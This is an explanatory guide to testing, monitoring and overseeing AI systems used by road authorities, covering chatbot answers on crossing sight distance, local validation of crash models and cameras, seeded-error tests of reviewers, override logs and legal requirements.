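Suppose an engineer plans a zebra crossing on a four-lane road with a 50 km/h limit. Drivers can see the crossing from 70 metres away. She tells a chatbot that the site looks suitable and asks it to confirm that the visibility is sufficient.

A poor answer agrees that the site is suitable. It cites "clause 6.4.2", calculates that drivers need 63 metres to stop, and concludes that the crossing complies and is safe to build. The arithmetic is correct for a common formula:

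stopping distance = vt + v²/(2a)

Here v is the speed in metres per second, t is the driver's reaction time and a is the braking rate. With t = 2.5 seconds and a = 3.4 m/s², a driver at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) needs 34.7 + 28.4 = 63 metres. But the answer assumes that drivers keep to the limit on a level road, and doesn't mention either assumption.

A good answer gives the same 63 metres, but adds that a driver at 60 km/h needs 83 metres and that 70 metres is enough only up to about 54 km/h. It asks for measured speeds, the gradient and whether anyone parks near the crossing. It also asks for the relevant page of the authority's manual instead of citing a clause from memory. It points out that a car stopping in one lane can hide a pedestrian from a driver in the next, a hazard the engineer didn't ask about. It says that a sight-distance calculation can't establish that the crossing is safe, and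 declines to certify the design.

The engineer then has several things to check:

- She opens the manual and confirms the formula, the reaction time and the braking rate.
- She repeats the arithmetic in a spreadsheet.
- She gets a speed survey. If many drivers travel at 58 km/h, they need about 78 metres, and the site fails.
- She measures the view on site at a time when vans are parked there.
- She looks for crossing designs that deal with the hidden pedestrian, such as signals or fewer lanes.

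Even a good answer may be incomplete. If a bus stopping beside a crossing blocks the view every ten minutes and nobody mentioned it, the chatbot's reply may not cover it. An engineer should write down her own concerns before reading the reply.

### Which model behaviours affect reliance

According to Ibrahim and colleagues, experiments have shown that telling people how certain a system is changes how much they rely on it. But language models can't yet express their uncertainty reliably, and they often sound confident by default. A chatbot's "I'm 95 percent sure" is text it generated, and there may be no record of how often it is right when it writes that. An engineer should give the figure little weight unless someone has tested it on similar questions.

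Citing a clause can raise or lower over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues list citations among the features that make a model seem like an expert, so a clause number may persuade people who never look it up. A quoted passage with a link to the page is better than a clause number alone. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can reduce over-reliance when they are easy to check.

No experiments seem to have tested whether engineers rely less on a model that asks for missing data. The Arkansas test shows only that current models will leave a field blank when told they may. But when a model asks about the speed survey, the engineer can at least see what the answer depends on, and she can't get the final result until she finds the missing information.

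Model output that contradicts an engineer's view also has an uncertain effect. It could lead her to reconsider a bad idea or abandon a good one. Siddique cites research in which cognitive forcing, steps that make people think for themselves before accepting a computer's answer, reduced over-reliance. A specific objection, such as "70 metres is too short at 60 km/h", might work similarly because the engineer can test it, unlike a general warning.

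A model that declines to certify a design avoids giving an assurance it can't support, but no experiment seems to have measured how this affects engineers. If every answer ends with the same disclaimer, people will probably stop reading it, so a refusal that names the missing evidence is more useful.

### Drafting inside transport agencies

Road agencies also produce many routine documents. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026) describes a system for Wisconsin's transportation department that drafts plans for managing traffic around roadworks. The researchers trained models on this task and ran them locally to prevent leaks of project information. The models found a reasonable share of the right strategies but tended to propose too many overall.

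Surplus suggestions can make a draft harder to check, even though an engineer can delete them. Suppose a project needs 10 measures and the draft lists 20, of which 8 are right. She has to recognise 12 plausible measures that don't belong and think of 2 that are missing, although a list of 20 already looks thorough. She could write down the measures she considers essential before opening the draft.

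One audit covered both Queensland's government chatbot, QChat, and the state's phone and seatbelt cameras. A chatbot is harder to audit than a camera because staff may ask it for anything from a polite email to an interpretation of a design rule. The number of users or questions can show how popular the chatbot is, but not how often staff accepted a wrong answer. To find that out, an agency would have to check the claims in a sample of finished documents against their sources.

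Draft rules need the most careful check, since a mistake in a rule affects every road the rule covers. A reviewer can look up each reference and test each number, but she also has to work through awkward cases. If a draft requires 70 metres of visibility at every crossing with a 50 km/h limit, she could check whether that distance is enough on a road where drivers usually travel at 60 km/h.

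## Testing a system on local roads before relying on it

An engineer can check one draft rule against a few awkward cases, but a system that produces thousands of predictions or flags needs testing on many of them. The supplier's test results can't replace a local test, because they come from roads, cameras and years that the supplier chose.

### The decision and the costliest error

An authority should first write down how it will use the system's output, because that determines what to test. Suppose a county will use crash predictions to choose 20 junctions a year for inspection. The most serious error would be to rank a dangerous junction so low that nobody inspects it, so the test should count the serious crashes that later happen at junctions outside the top 20. A police force that issues fines from camera flags should be more concerned about wrongful fines than missed offences.

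A system can be good enough for one purpose but not another. The streetlight software in the Oregon test found at least 90 percent of lights, which is useful for mapping lighting. But suppose a city has 1,000 crossings with one light each and 50 with none, and wants a list of the unlit ones. If the software misses a tenth of the lights, the list will contain 100 lit crossings and 50 unlit ones, so two-thirds of it will be wrong.

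The authority should also set the pass mark before it sees any results. Tan did this in a test of AI-assisted design for part of an aircraft wing. Some of the calculated stresses looked favourable, but the evidence that the calculation was precise enough didn't meet the standard set beforehand. The criteria for those stresses therefore didn't pass, and an engineer had to judge them.

### What to obtain from the supplier

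Before the test, the authority needs:

- the places, dates, weather and light conditions in the training data
- the exact definition of each output
- known failures, and any road users the system doesn't cover
- test results for each type of road, as well as the overall figure
- a history of software versions, with notice of future updates
- access to the outputs for cases the system did not flag.

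Software can give ordinary words unusual meanings. In a pilot in Bellevue, Washington, described by the National Academies, researchers classed a turning vehicle as "stopped" if it had stood still for ten video frames, or about a third of a second. A city engineer asked the researchers to explain the category, and an authority buying similar software should ask the vendor how its categories are defined.

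Gaps in coverage can be just as misleading. The University of Missouri-Columbia's *AI-Enabled Vision System for Intersection Analytics* (2025) describes a system that flags red-light violations on video. Its developers still have to extend it to pedestrians and cyclists and add more sensors where the cameras can't see. Someone who didn't know this could take a report with no cyclists as evidence that nobody cycles at that intersection.

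Training conditions can also differ from the real road in ways the results don't reveal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, describe an AI that sets speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. They trained it in a simulation where every sign had the same maximum limit. On the real road, six sign locations in each direction had lower maximums, and a separate safety rule had to correct the AI there whenever traffic was light.

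### Places and years the model has not seen

A crash model should predict crashes in places and years that its developers did not use to build it. If they test it on randomly chosen records, the training data may include the same junction a month earlier or the next junction along, which makes the test too easy. The county could have the supplier fit the model to data from 2018–2022, leaving out two districts, and then predict crashes for 2023–2025, including in those districts.

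Published models often lack this test. *Beyond Empirical Bayes* (2026) estimates crash rates from 13 years of data, assuming that roads and crash reporting stayed roughly the same. The paper suggests refitting the model on data from 2013–2022 and testing it on data from 2023–2025, but leaves this to future work. A county that wants to use such a model can ask for the results of a test like this first.

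*CHOIR* (2026) did test later years. It predicts a range of injury severities for each crash, and the range is meant to include the true severity 90 percent of the time. The ranges stayed close to that target even though the later years differed detectably from the years used to set them. But they averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 severity categories in these tests, and a range that wide can include the true severity without being much use to an engineer.

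The test period should cover unusual weeks too. Patel found that accuracy in London was 11 percentage points lower in holiday periods, regardless of the number of crashes. Patel also checked the test by shuffling the crash records among the road segments. The model's score fell from 75.6 to 23.1 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing. If a supplier's model still scores well on shuffled records, something is wrong with the test.

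To test image recognition software, someone has to establish the right answers without using the software's output. Oregon's transportation department ran its pilot in the region around Portland because it already had an inventory of streetlights on state highways there. It has no inventory for the neighbouring region, so staff would have to record the lights on a sample of roads there before relying on the software.

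The National Academies suggest reserving difficult cases for testing, such as unusual junctions or images in extreme weather, and looking for patterns in the failures. Software that always fails when there are trees in the background on a cloudy day is worse than software with scattered failures, even if both have the same overall score. A county with many tree-lined roads would see that failure often. Difficult cases need a separate score, because otherwise the overall error rate depends on how many of them the tester chose.

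### Adjusting a crash model to local records

Suppose the model predicts 200 crashes across a set of comparison sites where police recorded 260 over the same period. The adjustment factor is 260/200, or 1.3. Multiplying by this factor raises a prediction of 2 crashes at a junction to 2.6.

The comparison sites must be ordinary ones, because choosing sites with many recent crashes would make the factor too high through regression to the mean. Even with good sites, the factor is uncertain. With chance variation alone, a count of 260 has a 95 percent interval of about 229 to 294, which puts the factor between 1.15 and 1.47. The county should calculate the factor from one set of years and check it on another.

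After the adjustment, the total is correct by construction. It can still hide large errors, as this breakdown of the same 260 crashes shows:

| | Original prediction | Prediction × 1.3 | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban roads | 150 | 195 | 170 |
| Rural roads | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| By day | 150 | 195 | 180 |
| At night | 50 | 65 | 80 |
| No cyclist involved | 190 | 247 | 230 |
| Cyclist involved | 10 | 13 | 30 |

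The urban prediction is 25 crashes too high and the rural one 25 too low, so the errors cancel out in the total. A county that divided its budget in proportion to these predictions would give rural roads 25 percent of the money, although they have 35 percent of the crashes. The model also predicts fewer than half of the crashes involving cyclists, but there are so few of these crashes that the error hardly affects the total.

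Separate factors would be about 1.13 for urban roads and 1.8 for rural ones. Unlike a single factor, they can change the ranking of junctions. If the original predictions were 3 for an urban junction and 2 for a rural one, the single factor would raise them to 3.9 and 2.6, while separate factors would raise them to 3.4 and 3.6.

But the county can't keep splitting the data into smaller groups, because the estimates become too uncertain. The factor for cyclists would be 3, but it would rest on only 30 recorded crashes, so its 95 percent interval would run from about 2 to 4.3. These factors also can't correct for crashes that nobody reported.

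### What 300 correct outputs prove

Suppose staff check 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, and it would be smaller at any higher rate. At 95 percent confidence, the test therefore rules out only error rates above about 1 percent. The system could still make about 1,000 errors in 100,000 decisions.

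Tan gives the general rule, which is that after n checks with no errors, the upper limit is roughly 3/n:

| Outputs checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Errors in 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

The true rate may be much lower than the limit. But the limit has to be calculated separately for each group, so if only 30 of the 300 outputs came from night-time images, the error rate at night could still be as high as about 10 percent. If the staff find errors, the limit rises to about 1.6 percent for one error in 300 and about 2.6 percent for three.

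The rule also assumes that the checks are independent and that the software stays the same. If the authority checks three hundred images from one camera on one sunny afternoon, the result applies only to that camera on that afternoon. A second AI system is also a doubtful substitute for the human checker, because two models that agree may both be wrong. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models which found that their errors were substantially correlated.

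### Cases the system did not flag

Checking only the flagged cases measures precision but can't reveal omission errors. Suppose a phone-detection camera examines 100,000 drivers and flags 1,000, of whom 900 are holding phones. Its precision is 90 percent. If it missed 100 other drivers with phones, its sensitivity is also 90 percent, but if it missed 900, its sensitivity is only 50 percent, and the flagged images would look the same in both cases.

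A sample of 300 unflagged images is too small to tell these cases apart. Even if staff find no missed phones in the sample, the system could still have missed phones for 1 percent of the 99,000 unflagged drivers, or 990. If staff instead check 3,000 images and find 3 missed phones, that suggests about 99 missed phones in total and a sensitivity of about 90 percent, but the 95 percent interval still runs from about 76 to 98 percent.

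An authority can save work on rare events by using a second source, such as breakdown calls for stopped vehicles or hospital records for crashes. It can also stage events, for example by having people hold phones and wallets in cars on a closed road. Staged events show whether the system can detect a phone, but its sensitivity in traffic may be lower, since drivers using phones illegally often hold them out of sight.

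### Running the system without acting on it

The next step is a trial on live data in which the outputs don't affect decisions. The authority records each output with the time and the software version, and later compares it with what happened and with what the existing method would have done. Operators should not see the alerts during the trial, because they might act on a warning and prevent the crash it predicted.

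The Nashville system had such a trial from 1 January 2024 until it took control of the signs on 8 March. Zhang and colleagues fed it live sensor data and refined it until they were satisfied with its behaviour. They identified 546 unexpected slowdowns between January and June, a period that covered both the trial and live operation. The AI responded in under a minute on average, while the traffic centre's own records of such slowdowns began more than nine minutes after they started.

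That comparison somewhat favours the AI. The researchers found the slowdowns in data from the same roadside radar the AI uses, so a slowdown the radar missed would not count against it. Only 337 of the 546 events appeared in the traffic centre's records. A separate check was more independent because it used cameras along a 4.2-mile stretch. The system correctly warned drivers of slow traffic there 88.6 percent of the time, with 1.6 percent false warnings.

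A trial of this kind can't show how drivers will react to the AI's speed limits, because drivers never see them. Zhang and colleagues report a 26 percent lower crash rate after the launch, but they call this result preliminary. They also compare it with a period without any variable limits, so the comparison doesn't separate the AI's effect from that of the simpler program that ran the signs before it.

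Some trials don't establish whether a system works. Michigan's transportation department had several suppliers demonstrate video analysis at one location in southeast Detroit. The results suggested safety benefits, but limitations of the installation made those benefits hard to verify. Before a trial starts, an authority should check that the cameras cover enough of the road and that someone can establish the right answers to check the system's output against. The National Academies' *Implementing Machine Learning at State Departments of Transportation* (2024) has agencies return to an earlier planning step if a pilot shows that they need more data.

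### Conditions for use

If the system passes, the authority should limit its use to the conditions in which it passed. U.S. DOT (2025) reported on a competition in which all the teams used the same data to detect and predict conflicts between road users at intersections. It found that many teams achieved acceptable detection in ideal conditions, but that detection at night and in poor visibility had room for improvement. The speed and accuracy of real-time conflict prediction also needed further testing. An authority with similar results could use such a system to count road users by day, but wait for better evidence before using it to warn drivers.

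Software can enforce some conditions automatically. In Nashville, the speed limit may not drop by more than 10 mph from one sign to the next or exceed the maximum for that stretch. Zhang and colleagues say that up to 98 percent of the AI's decisions needed no correction, but that figure covers all hours and excludes the signs with lower maximums. In the eastbound peak, it was 86.5 percent, even with those signs excluded. The corrections suggest that the safety rules work, but the AI needed correction most often when the road was busiest.

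The authority should also decide in advance what staff will do if they can't use the system. A county can go back to its list of past crashes, and a control room can go back to fixed signal timings or patrols.

### Monitoring and suspension

A system that passed its test can get worse without any visible fault, so the authority should keep checking a random sample of outputs. Suppose the system had a 2 percent error rate in the test, and staff now check 200 outputs a month. They should find about 4 errors each month. The authority could suspend the system if staff find 10 or more in a month, which would happen by chance about once a decade if the error rate were still 2 percent. If the rate rose to 5 percent, staff would reach that threshold within two months about 79 percent of the time. One serious error whose cause also affects other outputs, such as a wrong speed limit in the database,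 should be enough to suspend all the affected outputs immediately.

Some changes should trigger a check before errors accumulate:

| Change | Possible sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone moves, replaces or fails to clean a camera | The share of vehicles flagged jumps or drops | Suspend that camera and check a new sample |
| A junction gets a new layout or speed limit | Outputs still fit the old road | Suspend use there until staff update the records |
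| A new estate or diversion changes the traffic | Recorded crashes move away from the predictions | Recalculate the local factor or refit the model |
| The supplier updates the software | The new version gives different answers on old cases | Keep the old version until the new one passes |

The figures can change without any fault in the software. In the earlier example of 10,000 drivers, the camera flagged 90 drivers who held phones and 60 who didn't. If half of the phone users put their phones away because of the camera, it will flag about 45 drivers correctly and still flag 60 wrongly, so its precision will fall from 60 to 43 percent. The software is no worse, but the authority has to decide whether the larger share of wrong flags is still acceptable.

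Data can also go missing without an error message. Patel downloaded a file of shops and other places for one London borough. The file seemed complete but held only 24 percent of the data. Comparing the number of records with the number in the previous download would catch this.

Test results apply only to the version tested. After an update, staff should run the old and new versions on a stored set of cases with known answers, then check some fresh cases in case the supplier has tuned the software to the stored set. The Nashville team tested each new version on live data for about a month, then against a checklist at the traffic centre. By December 2024, it had tested 16 releases this way. The International Transport Forum recommends that developers of crash models keep checking predictions against recent local data and retrain the models when needed.

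Monitoring an AI system depends on keeping its outputs. The *U.S. Department of Transportation Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) requires the department to monitor its AI continuously and retire or replace it when necessary. But it also requires the department to delete generative AI prompts and outputs after seven days. Staff must move any official records elsewhere before then, and anyone who wants to check a sample of chatbot answers at the end of the month would have to save those answers before they are deleted. The policy covers the department's own staff, not the state and local agencies it funds.

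### Agencies with little data and few staff

A small agency may object that it can't do all this. The Transportation Pooled Fund's *State DOT Council for Strategic AI Adoption* acknowledges that even some state agencies struggle to find the resources and expertise for AI. Lack of data is the harder problem, because more funding doesn't give an agency more crashes to study. If a county has 26 crashes where the model predicted 20, the factor is again 1.3, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.85 to 1.9, so the county can't tell whether the predictions are too low or too high.

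Neighbouring counties with similar roads could combine their records and calculate one factor. Agencies can also share tests of products. The U.S. DOT offers the data from its intersection competition on request. The International Transport Forum describes an accreditation scheme for road-feature data that shows the countries or road types in which a supplier falls short. In June 2026, FHWA's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Center of Excellence (AI COE)* (2026) announced a centre that is to provide shared models, datasets and help with purchasing. Much of this help is not yet available, and ITS JPO, the U.S. DOT's office for intelligent transport systems, says its testing resources are also under development.

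A shared test can rule out a bad product and show where to look for weaknesses, but it can't show that a product works with a town's own cameras. The town needs a local check for that, which is affordable if the task is narrow. U.S. DOT's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Projects Focusing on Guardrail Classification and Detection* (2025) reports that Nebraska's transportation department paid $25,000 each for pilots that found guardrails and pedestrian crossings in images the department already had. At a minute per image, one person could check 300 images in five hours.

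Testing a crash model takes far more data and skill. An agency that can't test one or find results from similar roads can keep ranking sites by several years of past crashes. Neither of the networks in Patel's London tests did better than that method.

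## Organising human review and responsibility

A system that passes its local test still makes mistakes. If 2 percent of its outputs are wrong, reviewers of 10,000 cases have to find 200 errors among 9,800 correct outputs. The authority can measure how many they find, which depends partly on how it organises their work.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

In a seeded error test, staff mix cases with known wrong outputs in with the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. Suppose staff plant 50 and the reviewers catch 35, or 70 percent. If the reviewers do equally well on the system's own errors, they will catch 140 out of 200 such errors and approve the other 60.

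With only 50 planted errors, the 95 percent interval for the catch rate runs from about 56 to 81 percent, so between 38 and 88 errors could remain. Planting 200 errors and catching 140 would narrow the interval to 63–76 percent. The test is much less precise for any one person. A reviewer who catches 7 of 10 has an interval of about 40 to 89 percent, which is too wide to justify disciplining her.

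The result also depends on which errors the staff plant. Suppose 25 are obvious, such as flagging a driver with two empty hands on the wheel, and 25 are subtle, such as flagging a driver who is holding a dark wallet like a phone. The reviewers catch 24 of the obvious errors and 11 of the subtle ones, again 35 in total. If four-fifths of the system's real errors are subtle, the reviewers will catch only about 54 percent of them all, and 91 will remain.

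Researchers who test AI programs as reviewers of scientific papers face the same problem. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that almost every program caught more planted errors when they were more blatant. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. All the programs missed the same seven, each of which was a deletion of information. Human reviewers may perform differently, but a road authority should also remove information from some test cases, such as the record of what the sign displayed. Litvak points out that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. An authority can reduce this problem by reusing errors that appeals or audits have already exposed.

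Reviewers can know that some cases are planted as tests, but not which ones. These cases should be rare, because people who find an error in every tenth case will probably look harder than they normally do. The software must remove each planted case after the decision so that no driver receives a fine for it. In a live control room, a planted alert could draw an operator away from a real stopped car. Testing operators on recorded footage is safer, although they will know they are taking a test.

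### Adding a second reviewer

A second reviewer with the same 70 percent catch rate would find 42 of the remaining 60 errors and leave 18, but only if the two people's mistakes are independent. They rarely are, because an error that one person misses is more likely to be a hard one. Suppose half of the 200 errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer catches 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones. Each reviewer still catches 70 percent overall, but together they miss 0.05² of the easy errors and 0.55² of the hard ones, which leaves about 31.

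That calculation assumes that neither reviewer has seen the other's decision. If the second reviewer sees that a colleague has approved each case and therefore examines only half of them properly, she catches at most 35 percent of the 60 errors and leaves at least 39.

Some evidence suggests that people working independently also struggle with cases the AI gets wrong. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten sets of yes-or-no judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI was wrong and one person had disagreed with it, a second person working alone was right only 47 percent of the time.

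A second reviewer has to examine more cases to find each error. Suppose each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct outputs. The first examines 10,000 cases and catches 140 errors, or one for every 71 cases. The second examines the 9,370 cases that the first approved and catches at most 42, or one for every 223. The second review also raises the number of correct outputs rejected from 490 to about 956. An authority that issues fines may accept this to avoid wrongful penalties, but in a control room it would mean dismissing more correct alerts about stopped vehicles.

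A second reviewer helps more if she works differently from the first. In Litvak's test, the best single program caught 71 errors and all the programs together caught 93, but Litvak didn't count false alarms, which combining programs can also increase. In a traffic case, the second reviewer could check the sign log or the parking rules instead of looking at the same photograph again.

Having two people oversee an AI system can also leave neither feeling responsible. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a template for documenting who oversees an AI system. Applying the template to a hiring system with two official overseers revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility.

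### Judging before or after seeing the output

Berger and colleagues used the same data to test a way to keep people's judgement independent. A person and the AI each judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The researchers simulated this by combining answers that people had already given without help. Across more than 41,000 judgements, this method was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. The gain ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 points, and 22 to 49 percent of cases needed the second person.

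Most of the improvement came from reducing under-reliance. When the AI was right and a person had first disagreed, people who saw its advice switched to it only 34 percent of the time, while the independent second person sided with the AI 71 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer 80 percent of the time, while the second person chose the correct answer only 47 percent of the time. Accuracy rose by 10.4 points in cases where the AI was right and fell by 11.9 points where it was wrong. The method improved accuracy overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases.

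An authority mainly worried about wrongful fines should therefore not copy this rule. It could instead drop every case where the first reviewer and the software disagree. This needs no second reviewer, but one reviewer's mistake is then enough for a real offence to go unpunished.

A reviewer who receives only flagged images knows the software's output before she opens them. To hide it, the authority has to mix in unflagged images, which adds work but would also reveal some missed offences.

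The evidence for having reviewers answer before they see the AI output is mixed. Morar's thesis found that answer order had no effect in simulated ramp metering. But seeing the output first can make reviewers agree with one another for the wrong reason. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five people reviewed AI-generated adverts using AI programs that pointed out faults. They accepted 75 percent of the faults reported in how the adverts showed the product, but only 46 percent were right when measured against labels from people who had not seen those reports.

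One of the two people who worked without the reports marked far fewer scenes than the other. When that person could see the reports, they marked 59 percent of scenes, close to their colleagues' 64 percent. The people working without the reports may have missed some real faults, so 46 percent could be too low. Still, when three reviewers who saw the same flag all approve a fine, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

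### How many cases to review, and for how long

Checking a random tenth of the 10,000 cases would catch about 14 of the 200 errors. This helps estimate the system's error rate, but it leaves 186 errors in place. If each error leads to a fine, somebody has to look at every case. Nobody can verify crash forecasts and signal timings one at a time, so the only practical check is to review a sample of results.

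Many tasks fall between these, such as drafting summaries of crash reports. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) offers a simple rule for them, which is to check a draft when the check is expected to save more time than it takes. The paper tested an AI reviewer on drafts that contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. Each lookup took 3 minutes, a full check took nine lookups, and an escaped error meant a loss of 10 hours. A full check therefore saves time if more than 27/600, or 4.5 percent, of drafts contain an error. For a person who needs 3 minutes and catches 70 percent of errors, the threshold is much lower, at 3/(0.7 × 600), or about 0.7 percent. The rule works only for errors whose harm the agency can express in staff time, which excludes a missed pedestrian hazard.

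In the same experiment, the AI reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. One lookup on each of nine drafts would therefore find almost three times as many errors, on average, as nine lookups on one draft. This is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests that checking every case quickly can catch more errors than checking a few thoroughly when all are equally likely to be wrong. Fines are different, because a better average does not help a driver whose own photograph was checked for only three seconds.

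Managers can calculate whether reviewers have enough time. Reviewing 10,000 images at 30 seconds each takes 83 hours. If the budget covers only 40 hours, reviewers have 14 seconds per image, and the authority should consider making the software flag fewer cases. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly. Some actions are due before a competent person could review them, however many staff are available. For these, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build and test, recommends that the system act within preset limits instead of waiting for approval. Adaptive traffic signals already work this way.

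Reviewers who check only what the software flags also miss the errors it cannot detect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of payments under the US food assistance program, in which AI could detect only some kinds of error. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it by adding ordinary review of unflagged ones. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, only 21 met the target by reviewing flagged cases alone. These results come from a simulation with assumed error rates, but the same problem applies to cameras and crash models.

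Without guidance, people may not choose a sensible sample of AI outputs to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most workshop participants overseeing an AI that graded tests began by regrading every test. They later found checking a subset more achievable, and favoured borderline cases and extreme scores. The workshops didn't measure whether this caught more errors. A road authority that does the same should also check some random cases, because reviewers can be wrong about where the software fails.

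### What the reviewer should see

Many designers try to help reviewers by showing them the AI's reasons. Berger and colleagues had data from 16 experimental conditions with such explanations and found no consistent improvement in people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. Expert dermatologists were no more accurate with explained advice than with plain advice. Judging separately still did better in 11 of the 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, a task at which unaided people were barely better than guessing.

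It seems more useful to give the reviewer whatever she would need to decide without the AI, such as the sign log for a speeding ticket. Gaube and colleagues distinguish having the information from noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If the sign log is in a separate program that the reviewer has no time to open, she has the information but can't notice or interpret it.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests auditing decision records for missing fields, which takes little work. If 300 of 1,000 approved speeding cases have no sign record attached, no reviewer could have checked the speed limit in those 300, however carefully they worked.

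### Who may override or stop the system

A reviewer should be able to reject one output without asking permission. If approval takes a click but rejection takes a form and a supervisor's signature, staff have a reason to approve. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, notes that some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, and lists this among the measures that still need evaluation. Such requirements may prevent careless rejections. An authority could remove the imbalance by also asking for a brief reason for approvals, although giving reasons slowed Morar's students without making them more accurate.

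Deciding whether to stop the whole system requires seeing results from more than one reviewer. A reviewer who rejects two tickets from one kerb can't tell whether her colleagues have rejected twenty more. Gaube and colleagues therefore separate the people who correct individual outputs from those who monitor the totals and can change or withdraw the system. A supervisor might be able to suspend a camera immediately, while someone else checks a new sample before deciding when to restart it.

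Formal authority to turn off a system only helps if the person knows when to act, is willing to act, and has something to switch to. An operator whose control room has no fallback plan will hesitate to turn off a faulty detector, even if she has the authority to. There seem to be no experiments on how different ways of assigning this authority affect road operations.

### Reading an override log

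An override log records when people reject or change an output. Suppose that in each of three offices, reviewers examine 10,000 outputs and override 150 of them, or 1.5 percent:

| | Errors in the system's outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 200 | 140 | 10 | 60 |
| Office B | 500 | 100 | 50 | 400 |
| Office C | 20 | 18 | 132 | 2 |

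Office C has an excellent system, but its reviewers reject too many outputs. Office B has a poor system, and its reviewers hardly check the outputs. The override rate can't distinguish these cases, because a low rate may mean a good system or inattentive reviewers, and a high rate may mean a bad system or overcautious reviewers.

The authority can estimate how many errors staff missed by combining the log with other checks. In Office A, rechecking the 150 overrides would show that 140 were justified. If staff caught 70 percent of the errors in the seeded test, the system made about 200 errors (140/0.7), and staff missed about 60. The authority should also check some approvals directly. If staff re-examine a random 300 of the 9,850 approved cases and find 2 errors, the estimate is about 66 errors among all approvals, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 20 to 240.

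*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes comparing the override rate with the system's measured error rate, and treats an operator who never overrides an imperfect system as not reviewing. This is fair when the operator has handled many cases, but it can be unjust when they have handled few. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, a reviewer has about a 61 percent chance of seeing no errors in 50 cases, but less than a 1 percent chance in 500.

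Comparisons of reviewers' override rates need similar care. A reviewer who overrides the AI four times as often as her colleagues may be careless, or she may be the only one handling images from a camera with a dirty lens. A reviewer's rate may fall because she has grown complacent or because the software was updated. The authority can tell these explanations apart by recording the camera, software version and review time with each decision.

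An override quota would make matters worse. Green notes that some European guidance treats decisions as automated if people agree with the system too often. If Office C required its reviewers to override 2 percent of outputs, they would have to override 200. Only 20 outputs were wrong, so they would reject at least 180 correct ones.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that they have two flaws. One is that they rely on oversight that most research shows people can't reliably provide. People accept wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

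The second flaw is that requiring a reviewer who can't catch the errors makes a faulty system look safe without making it safer. An agency can praise the software's accuracy when it buys the system and point to the reviewer when critics complain about mistakes. The reviewer may then take the blame, although she chose neither the software nor the time allowed for each case. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

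Green concludes that officials should improve or stop using an algorithm if they trust it so little that they expect people to override it often. That goes too far for some road systems. Queensland's reviewers reject most of what the phone-detection cameras flag, but the photograph usually shows what they need to make the judgement themselves.

The argument fits the Dutch parking fines and English speeding tickets much better, because a person's approval made them seem properly checked even though the photographs often couldn't show the error.

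Much of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and child welfare, where people often have to judge a forecast that nobody can verify at the time. Results vary even there, and Green cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts much of the criticism and agrees that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. It sets conditions for oversight, requiring that overseers have relevant information, the skill to interpret it, the authority to intervene and an intervention that works in practice. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it reduces harm, not by whether a reviewer is present. They tried their template in four fields, including air traffic control, and found that it exposed hidden risks and unclear roles. They didn't measure whether organisations that used it made fewer errors, so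 the conditions are plausible but largely untested in combination.

Green proposes applying a similar test earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human oversight works, and obtain public approval. A seeded error test could supply part of that evidence. If reviewers catch only 20 of 50 planted errors, the agency can't present their review as the main protection.

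Without such evidence, Green would not let the agency use the algorithm, while Gaube and colleagues leave open what should happen where effective oversight is impossible. Green's default is reasonable for fines, because the authority can choose not to issue them. It is harder to defend for a radar that detects stopped vehicles, because drivers would then have to wait for a patrol to find them or for someone to phone.

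### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic, because, as the European Commission explains, its failure could endanger people's lives and health. A detector that warns drivers of a stopped car would probably qualify, but a tool that ranks junctions for next year's budget is a less obvious case. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines classify a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved, so an authority can't avoid the classification by having an operator confirm each alert.

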